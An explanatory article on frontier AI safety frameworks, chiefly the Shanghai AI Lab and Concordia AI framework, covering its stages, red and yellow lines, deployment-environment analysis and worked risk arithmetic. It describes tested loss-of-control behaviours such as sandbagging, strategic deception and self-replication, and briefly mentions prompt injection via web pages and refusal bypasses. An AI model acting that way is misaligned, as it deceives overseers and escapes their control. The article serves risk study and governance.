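# Frontier AI risk management frameworks: the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI framework and its counterparts

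## What is a frontier AI risk management framework?

A frontier AI risk management framework is a published document that sets out how a developer of frontier AI models identifies, measures, limits and oversees their catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone start an epidemic or shut down a power grid. Frontier models are general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of the day. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), the purpose of such a framework is to keep these risks at an acceptable level. This requires defining what is acceptable, preferably before the model is built.

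Companies use different names for the same kind of document. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. In China, Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (the "Shanghai framework") in July 2025 and a second version in July 2026. Its six stages have names familiar from industrial risk management, which makes it a convenient introduction to these documents.

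### Why ordinary product safety falls short

AI companies have ordinary risk policies too. The explanation for the separate documents in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) is that conventional risk management may not be adequate for some risks. (The Forum is an industry association of large AI developers.)

Part of the trouble is that developers don't decide in advance everything a model will be able to do. A language model learns from an enormous collection of text, and its developer has to test it to find out whether it can, say, troubleshoot a virology experiment. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early paper on the subject, lists among the problems peculiar to frontier models that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. For example, OpenAI built deep research as a research assistant that compiles reports from the web. METR's *Common Elements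 of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that OpenAI found models of this sort, before safeguards, were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

The same language model may also be used in a hospital, a bank and a hobbyist's home within a week of its release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a change of setting can alter a model's risk considerably even when its capabilities stay the same. A developer who tests only the intended use therefore covers only a small part of how the model may be used.

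Capabilities also spread, most clearly through open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves, also called weights) anyone can download, run and modify. People often call these models "open source", though most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. Tse and colleagues observe that a company can open a closed model later but cannot take back an open one. This makes a release harder to undo than the sale of a product, which a manufacturer can at least try to recall.

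Frontier AI has very little accident history. Aviation safety rests on decades of carefully investigated crashes and near misses, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted epidemics. A developer therefore can't estimate the yearly probability of such an event by counting past cases. It has to infer what a person might do with a model in the real world from what the model does in tests, and much can go wrong in that inference.

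### The cycle that industry uses

Other industries manage risk with a common procedure, whose best-known statement is ISO 31000, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. A companion standard, IEC/ISO 31010, lists techniques for assessing risk, from structured interviews to fault trees (diagrams of the combinations of failures that would cause an accident).

The procedure is iterative. An organisation first sets its scope and its criteria, meaning how much of each kind of risk it will accept. It then identifies the risks and analyses how likely and how severe the harm from each would be. Next it evaluates them, which here means comparing the results with the criteria. If a risk is too high, the organisation treats it and repeats the assessment. It monitors, consults and keeps records throughout.

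For example, engineers at a waterworks that stores chlorine might identify a sticking valve as a way for gas to escape (the figures here are invented). They estimate from maintenance records that this would cause a leak about once in 1,000 years, which is ten times the works' limit of once in 10,000 years. They fit a second valve, which fails on one occasion in a hundred. If the valves fail independently, both will fail about once in 100,000 years, which is within the limit. The independence assumption needs careful checking because the same corrosion might seize both valves, but the engineers at least know which assumption to check.

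Every step of that calculation depends on a failure rate, which AI developers lack. Frontier frameworks still follow the outline of the industrial procedure. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* divides them into four components, including risk identification and risk governance, and finds the same four in ISO 31000. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares the two traditions, calls the developers' frameworks agile and pragmatic, but finds that they often don't state explicitly what "risk" means, why a threshold sits where it does, or how a test result translates into likelihood and severity. Adopting the stages of ISO 31000 gives a developer a place to write that reasoning down, but doesn't supply the missing failure rates.

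### Six stages and one example

Shanghai AI Lab lists the stages of its framework as risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. Suppose a developer has trained a chat model that turns out to be very good at biology, and wants to offer it to the public through a website.

In the identification stage, the developer writes down what could go wrong, in this case that a person with little training might use the model to obtain and spread a dangerous pathogen. Tse and colleagues, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, name threat modelling and risk taxonomies as two established methods for this stage. In threat modelling, analysts work out the path an attacker would take to cause the harm. Risk taxonomies are classified lists of harms to check against.

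At the thresholds stage, the developer decides how much risk is too much. A threshold is a limit fixed in advance, so that crossing it forces a decision people might otherwise put off. The Shanghai framework has red lines for outcomes that must not happen and yellow lines that give early warning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes one of the framework's red lines for biology as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", which fits the example exactly.

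A capability threshold is a level of ability in the model at which a framework requires new safeguards, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself, like the waterworks' limit of one leak in 10,000 years. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared in December 2025. They appeal to developers, who can already test for an ability but have no record from which to calculate the likelihood of an attack. However, a capability threshold does not by itself indicate how probable the harm is.

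At the analysis stage, the developer assesses how close the model is to the line. For biology, the Shanghai framework prescribes benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) such as WMDP-Bio, which covers hazardous biological knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks. The developer also has to consider who could access the model and in what setting, since a model with a high score poses a different risk in a locked laboratory than on a public website. Tse and colleagues recommend analysis before development, before release, and continuously after release.

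The next stage, risk evaluation, is the judgement of whether the analysed risk is acceptable. (AI researchers usually use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model, but those tests belong to the analysis stage.) The Shanghai framework sorts models into a green, yellow or red zone, each with its own rules for deployment. If the biology model has crossed a yellow line but no red one, it falls in the yellow zone, and the developer may not put it online with only the usual precautions.

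A mitigation is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm. Tse and colleagues describe the yellow-zone measures in version 2.0 as checks on users' identity, restrictions on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how customers deploy it. Our developer might block detailed questions about dangerous pathogens and open the full model only to biologists whose employers it has verified. Some risk will remain, because a determined user may get round the filter or borrow a colleague's account. The developer must judge this residual risk before release. If it is still too high, the developer adds measures and goes back to the evaluation stage.

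If the same model had open weights, no one could check users' identities or block their questions. Tse and colleagues conclude that residual risk would then depend largely on whether the model's safety training survives further training by other people, and a small number of harmful examples can undo that safety training.

Governance, the last stage on the list, covers who is responsible for making sure the other stages are carried out. Version 2.0 provides for risk committees, review boards and internal lines of accountability. In the example, somebody needs the authority to delay the launch when the sales department has already announced a date, and somebody has to reopen the risk assessment if a user later finds a way round the filter. Governance has to be in place from the first stage, because otherwise nobody can hold the developer to a threshold once the test results are inconvenient.

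### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. OpenAI followed in December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing frameworks, and four more joined later.

METR compared three policies in August 2024. By December 2025 it counted twelve, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. By that count, at least eight of the twenty signatories had not published the framework they promised. All twelve policies describe safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability, but only eight state conditions under which the company would halt development of a model.

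The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. All five were already on METR's list, so the count stays at twelve. The Institute also found that the newer versions sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so publication is no longer purely voluntary.

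None of the twelve companies on METR's list is Chinese, although some Chinese companies had signed the Seoul commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written after the Shanghai framework first came out, reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments and that compliance was patchy worldwide.

### The Shanghai framework and its authors

Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Shanghai AI Lab) is a state-backed research institute. Concordia AI describes itself as an independent social enterprise working on AI safety and governance, with particular attention to catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Before the two published their joint framework, *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), the paper behind the Laboratory's safety research, already contained the framework's red and yellow lines. The yellow line was meant to complement and extend policies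 such as Anthropic's. The "45°" refers to a diagonal on a graph, representing the principle that safety should rise in step with capability.

The framework and the reports on tests made with it have separate version numbers, which are easy to confuse. The first test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), appeared in the same month as the framework. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published version 1.5 of the report under the same title. This version covers a new round of tests, but the project page for Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* labels it "F1.5", which makes it look like a new edition of the framework.

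| Date | Document | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Shanghai framework, version 1.0 | The six stages, with red and yellow lines |
| July 2025 | First test report | Tests of frontier models in seven risk areas |
| February 2026 | Test report, version 1.5 | Newer models and benchmarks |
| July 2026 | Shanghai framework, version 2.0 | Revised framework |
| Later in 2026 | Open-weight companion | The six stages adapted to models that anyone can download |

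Concordia AI wrote the open-weight companion with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM family of models.

The Shanghai framework is best read as non-binding guidance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes it as an exemplar for developers of general-purpose models to adopt, and the companion is also a set of recommendations to developers. AI Frontiers calls the framework the Laboratory's "own risk mitigation strategy", which sounds more like a company policy, but the Laboratory has used it mainly to assess frontier models in general, and Concordia AI's business is safety and governance.

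This makes the Shanghai framework different in kind from Anthropic's or OpenAI's, despite the similar vocabulary. When a company publishes a framework for its own models, outsiders can compare what it promised with what it then released. They can do this with the Shanghai framework only for a developer that has adopted it.

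## Which harms count as catastrophic, and how are they identified?

The Shanghai framework starts from four classes of risk: misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risk. Misuse occurs when someone deliberately uses a model to help them do harm. An accident occurs when a model or its operator unintentionally makes a mistake in a place where mistakes can do serious damage, such as the control room of a power station. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside effective human oversight and people cannot readily regain it. Systemic risks come from many AI systems spreading through a society at once, so a developer can't find them by testing one model.

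Shanghai AI Lab's first test report, which applied version 1.0 of the framework, covers seven narrower harms. Three are forms of misuse: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and persuasion and manipulation. Three are forms of loss of control: strategic deception, self-replication, and "uncontrolled AI R&D". Strategic deception includes "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly in a test to hide what it can do. Self-replication means that an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) sets up a working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The report uses "uncontrolled AI R&D" to mean a model that appears to pursue its developers' objective while secretly pursuing a different one. The seventh harm, collusion, is systemic. The report defines it as a group of AI agents impersonating people and working together to cheat their targets out of money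 or sensitive information.

The testers left out accidents. Tse and colleagues give an example from open-weight models. If a large share of the products on the market are built on a few base models, a flaw in one of those models can make many products fail at once.

The tests covered only risks that posed a significant threat to public health, national security or the stability of society. The testers worried that such risks could escalate rapidly, cause severe harm and be unprecedented in scope. They did not define any of these criteria by a number of deaths or a dollar amount. A chatbot that gives one patient the wrong dose would clearly not qualify and one that helps someone start an epidemic would, but the developer has to judge the cases in between.

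Version 2.0 has the same four classes but changes which harms have red lines. According to Tse and colleagues, these harms are cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Chemical risks are now listed separately, whereas the first test report combined them with biological risks. The list doesn't include accidents or systemic risks, so a developer following the framework has to look for some kinds of harm that have no red lines.

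Other documents categorise the risks differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) collects earlier overviews, most of which include some version of misuse and of AI escaping control, though one gives overreliance on AI its own category. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, separates risks inherent in the technology from those that arise in its application and those that follow as secondary effects in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) classifies model behaviour into abuse potential (such as giving in to prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), concerning propensities (such as deceiving the user), and dual-use capabilities (such as hacking). These categories are convenient for engineers, who can measure behaviour, but harm that occurs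 when a badly run hospital uses a well-behaved model is harder to classify.

Loss of control is the least settled of these terms. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of it for AI in the Chinese literature. The general Chinese word can mean either that a thing stops working according to rules or human wishes, or that people lose the ability to steer it. The second sense matters more for a catastrophe. The first can occur without it, as when an agent starts deleting files against instructions but an engineer switches it off within a minute.

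### Working backwards from a harm

The quickest way to identify risks is to go through an existing taxonomy and ask whether the new model could bring about each entry. Developers can also review the published evidence or question experts systematically. IEC/ISO 31010, the standard on assessment techniques, covers both methods, and Tse and colleagues quote its advice to give "due recognition" to human and organisational factors. For example, an electrical engineer who knows which equipment is fragile may not know that the night shift shares one password.

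In threat modelling, analysts start with the harm and work backwards. Suppose the harm is a week-long regional blackout caused by criminals. The criminals must disable some equipment before the utility's staff can stop them. Before that, they must understand how the equipment works, and before that, get into the utility's network. For each step, the analysts ask who might attempt it, what those people can already do, and where most of them would fail.

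An example with invented figures shows why the last question matters most. Suppose a criminal group has a 1 in 2 chance of getting into the network, a 1 in 50 chance of then working out how to disable the equipment, and a 1 in 2 chance of doing it before anyone intervenes. Multiplied together, these give the group a 1 in 200 chance of causing the blackout.

An AI model that made the group certain to break into the network would only double its overall chance, to 1 in 100. A model that instead supplied the missing engineering knowledge, raising the middle figure from 1 in 50 to 2 in 5, would increase the overall chance twentyfold, to 1 in 10. More generally, if attackers get through a step with probability *p*, help with that step alone can multiply their overall chance by at most 1/*p*. A model could therefore make the most difference at the bottleneck, the step with the smallest *p*.

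Tse and colleagues call such an ability a bottleneck capability, meaning that its presence or absence most directly determines whether the harm can happen. A developer that has identified the bottleneck knows what to test. For instance, the first test report included a test of whether models can find mistakes in laboratory protocols, on the grounds that such help could lower the technical barriers to biological weapons. A high score on a general biology exam would be weaker evidence of that risk, because many people already have textbook knowledge.

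The bottleneck also depends on the attacker. A foreign intelligence service has its own engineers, so the model in the blackout example would add little to its chances of success. The Shanghai framework therefore uses what it calls E-T-C analysis, which considers the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability together. In the blackout example, the environment corresponds roughly to who can use the model and under what supervision, the threat source to the criminal group, and the enabling capability to the engineering knowledge.

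Threat models are less exact than they look. Nobody has counted how often criminals fail to understand a substation, so the 1 in 50 would in practice be an expert's guess. Attackers may also find a route the analysts missed. And once an AI model has removed one bottleneck, some other step becomes the hardest, so analysts have to redo their work for a more capable model even if the original analysis was right.

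### Finding what nobody thought to look for

These methods are little help in identifying a harm that nobody has imagined. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes open-ended red-teaming alongside literature review and risk modelling. In open-ended red-teaming, testers try to make a model do harmful things without a fixed list of what to try.

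Models sometimes develop abilities that their developers did not plan. In August 2026, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 under the title "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities". The two abilities naturally go together, since a model that is good at writing programs may well be good at finding security flaws in them. A developer that classified the model as a coding assistant and checked only the risks listed for that category could have missed its cyber capabilities.

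*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies and gave most of them close to zero for identifying unknown risks. They relied mainly on risk categories chosen in advance. The scores measure only what the companies wrote down. Some may do more exploratory testing than they publish, but outsiders cannot check this.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, combines a fixed list of risks with a structured search for others. The search covers the model's capabilities, other possible sources of risk, and information that doesn't depend on the specific model. This at least makes looking beyond the list an explicit task, though a developer can follow every step and still fail to think of a risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification*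 (2025) compares the practice of eight developers with the Code's procedure.

### How many deaths, how many dollars?

After finding a possible harm, a developer has to decide whether it is big enough to count as catastrophic. Some documents give figures for this, but the figures differ enormously.

| Document | Term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property |
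| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk | No figure | No figure |

New York's legislature originally used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured. Later amendments aligned the Act with California's law.

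California's definition also requires that the deaths or losses arise from a single incident and that the model did one of three things: gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The law excludes harm from information that was already publicly available in much the same form.

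Suppose a gang instructs an AI agent to rob a payments company, and the agent, working alone, steals $3 billion over one weekend without hurting anyone. This meets California's definition, because the model committed theft without human oversight and the loss exceeds $1 billion. It does not meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm", which would require a loss many times larger.

If the gang had approved every step, the same theft would probably not count in California either, even though the payments company would still have lost $3 billion. The gang would have been supervising the model, and the clause on expert-level help applies only to weapons.

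The theft would fall under cyber offence, one of the four risks named in the EU Code. The others are loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample framework based on the Code, describes systemic risks as foreseeable large-scale harms to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to public security, or to society as a whole. The Code leaves room for argument over whether $3 billion is large-scale, which is a weakness if a developer is looking for an excuse. But a definition without figures can cover damage that is hard to measure, such as a loss of fundamental rights.

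The numbers alone are a poor basis for ranking these documents, because their definitions serve different purposes. OpenAI uses its definition to choose which abilities to track before any harm has happened, and a company might reasonably track an ability that could kill thousands while handling smaller harms under other policies. The laws' definitions determine which risks a developer must address and report on. Figures are still useful because without them it's hard for outsiders to show that a company has left out a risk it should have included. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises developers for using "severe" without a measure.

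### The dispute over persuasion

Large-scale persuasion is one of the core domains of the Shanghai framework, and Liu and colleagues kept it when they reduced the tests to five areas in February 2026. American developers have been less consistent. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework but removed it in April 2025, choosing to address it through usage rules and misuse investigations instead. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September. The EU Code also lists harmful manipulation, but SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not.

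An example supports including persuasion. Suppose that AI-written messages, each tailored to its reader, persuade parents in several countries to refuse a vaccine, and 3,000 children die over two years. That is as many deaths as in a serious terrorist attack, with no need for a laboratory or a weapon. The death toll would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, although persuasion is no longer on OpenAI's list of risks. California's law would not cover the case, because the deaths did not result from a single incident and the model did none of the three things the law lists.

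OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk help explain the omission. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new" (beyond what was possible before), and the harm must be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion does not clearly meet several of these criteria. Propaganda is very old, its effects build up slowly, and people who are persuaded can change their minds again. Persuasion also works through people's own decisions, so it's difficult to say how many of the 3,000 deaths the model caused and how many would have followed from rumours already circulating.

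To sway a country, a propagandist needs text, a way to put it in front of millions of people, and their trust. A language model plainly helps with the text, but better text won't add much if the bottleneck is distribution or trust. However, a chatbot that millions of people already consult every day has both, and a model that builds a relationship with each user over months might gain more trust.

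The first test report is decent evidence that models can change minds in conversation, but rather weak evidence that they could manipulate a population. It placed most models in the yellow zone for persuasion because they were effective at shifting opinions in dialogue. But the testers counted shifts in the opinions of humans or of other models, and took a significant shift as a sign of successful persuasion and manipulation. By that measure, a model that uses good evidence to talk somebody out of a false belief has also succeeded. The testers' own definition gives special weight to influence that is hidden, unfair or against the person's interests. This is the dangerous kind, but the size of a shift doesn't show which kind of influence produced it.

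Politics probably also contributes to the difference. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the Chinese Communist Party's focus on information content as unwavering, and also finds newer concerns about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter, reports on a Chinese standard for AI incidents that gives large-scale misinformation as an example of the most serious kind. The risk can still be real, and the EU reached a similar conclusion from a very different political tradition. But somebody has to define "harmful" influence carefully, because a government or a company could otherwise apply the word to opinions it dislikes.

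Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told CNA in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them. Persuasion fits that description fairly well. Few people deny that AI can be used for propaganda, and the disagreement is mostly about whether a framework for catastrophes should cover it.

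### Short lists and long lists

The same question arises for other social harms. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on the 2025 Athens Roundtable, covers children's safety, autonomous weapons, human rights and AI control of critical infrastructure, as well as the usual categories of weapons and cyberattacks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists biased outputs that worsen inequality as a significant safety risk of frontier AI.

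According to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry keeps the list short because these frameworks are an extra layer of scrutiny for the most severe, large-scale risks, and ordinary policies cover the rest. Companies have few people who can build a good threat model for a biological weapon, and those people can't also investigate bias in job applications. A threshold is also supposed to be able to stop a release. If a company sets thresholds for thirty harms, some warning will always be active, and staff will learn to ignore warnings.

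However, a short list tends to favour harms that are easy to picture and test, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, which involve identifiable attackers and measurable skills. A gradual handover of decisions to AI systems that no one properly supervises involves neither, and a company's "ordinary policies" may not cover it. Companies also write their own lists, so they have a reason to leave out the harms their products are most likely to cause.

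These arguments apply to different stages of the work. Listing a harm for identification takes a developer little effort, and leaving it off may mean that nobody looks for it. Setting a threshold takes more effort and makes sense only if somebody can tell when a model has reached it. In the first test report, for example, the testers measured how groups of AI agents collude to commit fraud, but they did not assign any model to a green, yellow or red zone because they could not assess the risk from a model's capability alone.

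## How does the Shanghai framework set its red and yellow lines?

The Shanghai framework sets red lines at unacceptable real-world outcomes, such as criminals obtaining a dangerous pathogen. Its yellow lines are early warnings that a developer can observe beforehand, such as a model correcting mistakes in a laboratory procedure.

The framework needs both red and yellow lines because nobody can test directly for the harm, for example by giving a model to terrorists to see whether they kill people with it. Engineers at the waterworks with the chlorine tank have a similar problem. They want to keep gas from reaching the neighbouring houses, but an alarm there would go off too late, so they put a sensor in the valve room and act when it detects a trace of gas.

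The yellow line has to be low enough to give the developer time to add safeguards. Suppose (with invented figures) that a developer's models gain 10 points every six months on a test of hacking skill, and that a score of 80 would make a disastrous attack plausible. If the developer needs nine months to build extra safeguards, it must start when its models score 65. But if it tests only every six months, a model could pass 65 just after one test and reach 75 before the next. To allow for that gap, the yellow line should be at 55. It should be lower still if the tests understate what the model can do, since users may later find an ability that the testers missed.

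A yellow line also helps developers decide where to focus their effort. *Towards AI-45° Law* proposed only basic tests for models below the line and more rigorous assurance for those above it.

The first test report describes yellow lines slightly differently, as concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to the unacceptable outcome. A developer needs a scenario to choose what to measure as an indicator. For instance, threat modelling might describe someone with little training using a chatbot to rescue failing experiments, and the developer then looks for a test of whether the model could give that help. If the scenario is wrong, perhaps because failed experiments aren't what stops such people, a high score on the test is weak evidence that the red line is close.

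Calling a red line an outcome is somewhat awkward. Tse and colleagues' release rules refer to models that cross red lines, yet a model that nobody has released hasn't caused any outcome. If the definition were taken literally, a developer could apply the red line only after a disaster. The sensible reading is that a model crosses the line when releasing it in a given setting would make the outcome a serious prospect.

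### The lines in each domain

Version 2.0 sets out its red and yellow lines in tables grouped by domain. Tse and colleagues adopt these lines in the open-weight companion but don't reprint the tables, and the Laboratory's test reports of July 2025 and February 2026 came out before version 2.0. These documents show what each line is about and what kind of warning the Laboratory looks for, but not version 2.0's exact wording.

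In cyber offence, the concern is attacks that could threaten public safety or national security. The first test report describes two tests for warning signs. One is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must break into a server and find a particular piece of text. In the other, the model must, on its own, analyse a vulnerability and write a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The second task is closer to a real attack, because a capture-the-flag exercise normally has a solution that somebody planned in advance, and an attacker on a real network can't assume one exists.

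The red line for biology quoted earlier, on lowering the barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful agents, applies well before anyone dies, because it concerns people gaining the means to cause an epidemic. A developer need not predict whether they would go through with it. Besides the test on laboratory protocols, the testers examined models for hazardous biological knowledge, the ability to reason with it, and refusal of inappropriate requests for it. Developers should look at knowledge and refusal separately, since a clever prompt may get round a model's refusal but can't extract hazardous knowledge the model doesn't have.

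For chemistry, the testers used a similar test of knowledge, reasoning and refusal, but had no equivalent of the test on laboratory protocols. The chemical warning was therefore less informative about practical help, because someone who can explain how a nerve agent affects the body may still be unable to make one.

Version 2.0's red line for persuasion concerns large-scale influence, which a dialogue test can't show by itself. A developer therefore has to combine the test result with facts about its product, such as how many people use the model and whether it retains information about them from month to month.

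The warnings for loss of control are the most varied. Besides self-replication and sandbagging, the testers looked for "dishonesty under pressure", in which a model contradicts its own internal beliefs to make a person accept a false statement. This is harder to establish than an ordinary error because the testers first need evidence of what the model believes.

Shanghai AI Lab distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss, in which human oversight gradually declines. The tests in the first report concern the active kind. Passive loss could occur if a company let an AI system approve small purchases, then large contracts, and finally the annual budget, because checking its decisions was tedious. This could happen without the system copying itself or hiding an ability.

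Part of this list goes back to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West, which *Towards AI-45° Law* drew on in proposing red lines. The Dialogues had proposed red lines in five areas: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, assistance with weapons, cyberattacks, and deception. Most of these have a fairly clear counterpart in version 2.0. Mass persuasion, which is on the version 2.0 list, has no counterpart among the five areas unless "deception" is read broadly enough to include it, and the Laboratory tests deception mainly as a route to loss of control.

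### From version 1.0 to version 2.0

Version 1.0 set lines for the seven areas that the first test report covers, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* newsletter on the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai.

In version 2.0, loss of control is a single domain, which presumably covers uncontrolled AI R&D, strategic deception and self-replication. Merging them could be an improvement if it makes developers consider these abilities together, because a model that can copy itself and hides its abilities in tests is more worrying than two models that each do one of these.

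Collusion, as a systemic risk, does not clearly fit in the new list. Separate red lines for biology and chemistry make sense because the two fields differ in materials, skills and bottlenecks. A shared red line could also let a developer offset a bad result in one field with a reassuring result in the other.

Version 2.0 has a shorter list but is not necessarily more lenient, because one broad line on loss of control could cover more than three narrow ones, depending on its wording.

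### Environment, source and capability

The framework derives its red and yellow lines from E-T-C analysis. E is the deployment environment, which Tse and colleagues define as the operational context and constraints within which a model is deployed. It includes the field of use, users, applicable regulations, infrastructure and available oversight. A model that suggests drug doses to a pharmacist, who checks them, is in a different environment from one that sends the same doses straight to an infusion pump.

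The T, or threat source, is whoever or whatever could trigger the harm. It can be a criminal, a tired operator, a faulty connection between two software systems, or the model itself if training has left it with goals its developers didn't intend. For systemic risks, Shanghai AI Lab identifies the source as a mismatch between the technology and existing institutions.

The C stands for enabling capability, the abilities that make a particular scenario possible when the model runs without additional safeguards. These include abilities the developer planned, such as coding, and any that emerged in training.

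A harmful scenario needs all three dimensions. A skilled criminal who can't reach the model gets no help from it, and one who can reach it gets little help if the model is bad at the task. Tse and colleagues, writing about open-weight models, recommend judging the dimensions together instead of testing each separately, and they add society's ability to withstand the harm as a fourth. With separate tests, a highly capable model would fail even in a locked laboratory with three users, while a model that barely passed every test would go ahead even though the combination might be dangerous.

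The red line can therefore stay where it is while the level of capability that causes concern changes. Tse and colleagues argue that closed models can have higher thresholds than open ones because the provider can restrict access and its safeguards reduce the risk. They add that this assumes effective internal governance. For example, monitoring doesn't justify a higher threshold if nobody reads the reports.

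Developers also have to avoid counting the same safeguard twice. Enabling capability means what the model can do without safeguards, but Tse and colleagues also say that developers can assess a closed model as they intend to run it, with refusal training and monitoring in place. Either method can work if the developer uses it consistently. Suppose a filter stops 90 of every 100 dangerous requests. If a developer relies on that filter to rate the model's capability as low, and again to rate the environment as safe, it is in effect assuming that 99 of the 100 requests fail.

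### One model, two launches

Suppose a developer has a model that is good at finding software flaws and writing exploits. It first offers the model to 200 security firms whose identity and business it has checked. The firms receive only text answers, and the developer's staff review suspicious sessions. A year later, the developer puts the same model on a public website and gives it a web browser and a command line, so it can run programs. In this example, the red line is an attack that shuts down a hospital network, and the developer will accept at most one such attack in ten years. All the figures are invented.

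| | Security firms, text only | Public, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | 4,000 | 2 million |
| Share who attempt an attack in a year | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Attempted attacks | 2 | 2,000 |
| Attempts left after monitoring stops half | 1 | 1,000 |
| Chance that each remaining attempt succeeds | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| Expected successful attacks per year | 0.01 | 50 |

The first launch would lead to about one successful attack in a century, well within the limit. The public launch, with the same model parameters, would lead to 50 a year, which is 500 times the limit.

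The tools account for a fivefold increase in the risk. In the first launch, an attacker had to run each program by hand and paste the error messages back into the chat. With a command line, the model can run the program, read the error and keep trying on its own. This changes the enabling capability even though the developer hasn't retrained the model. The other factor of 1,000 comes from the larger and less carefully selected group of users.

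The developer can use the breakdown to see which fixes would work. If it removed the tools but kept the public website, it would still expect ten successful attacks a year. If it kept the tools and relied on monitoring to bring the risk back to the level of the first launch, the monitoring would have to stop 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts. Restricting the exploit-writing ability to vetted users looks much more practical. A real developer wouldn't know these rates precisely, but rough estimates are enough when two launches differ by a factor of 5,000.

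Attackers are only one source of threat. If an honest user of the public version asks the model to test her own website, the model might accidentally access a neighbouring site on the same server. An attacker could also plant instructions on a web page for the model to read. Neither problem would have arisen in the same way in the first launch, when the model could only produce text.

For loss of control, giving vetted firms access can be riskier than offering a public chat page. Suppose one of these firms connects the model to its customers' networks and lets it change their security settings. The developer knows who the users are, which protects well against misuse but does little to contain a model that tends to evade oversight. Such a model can do more with this access than it could on a public chat page without tools. The developer therefore has to repeat the E-T-C analysis for each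 domain, because a single risk rating for "vetted customers" would obscure this difference.

The model crossed a yellow line at the first launch if the line is a warning about ability, but not until the public launch if the line requires a full threat scenario, with an attacker and a setting. Recording the warning at the first launch is safer, because only the setting keeps the risk down and a product manager can change it in an afternoon. Tse and colleagues list changes in tool use, agent capabilities and the mode of release among the events after which developers should test again, and the public launch involves all three.

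### What the AI-45° Law contributes

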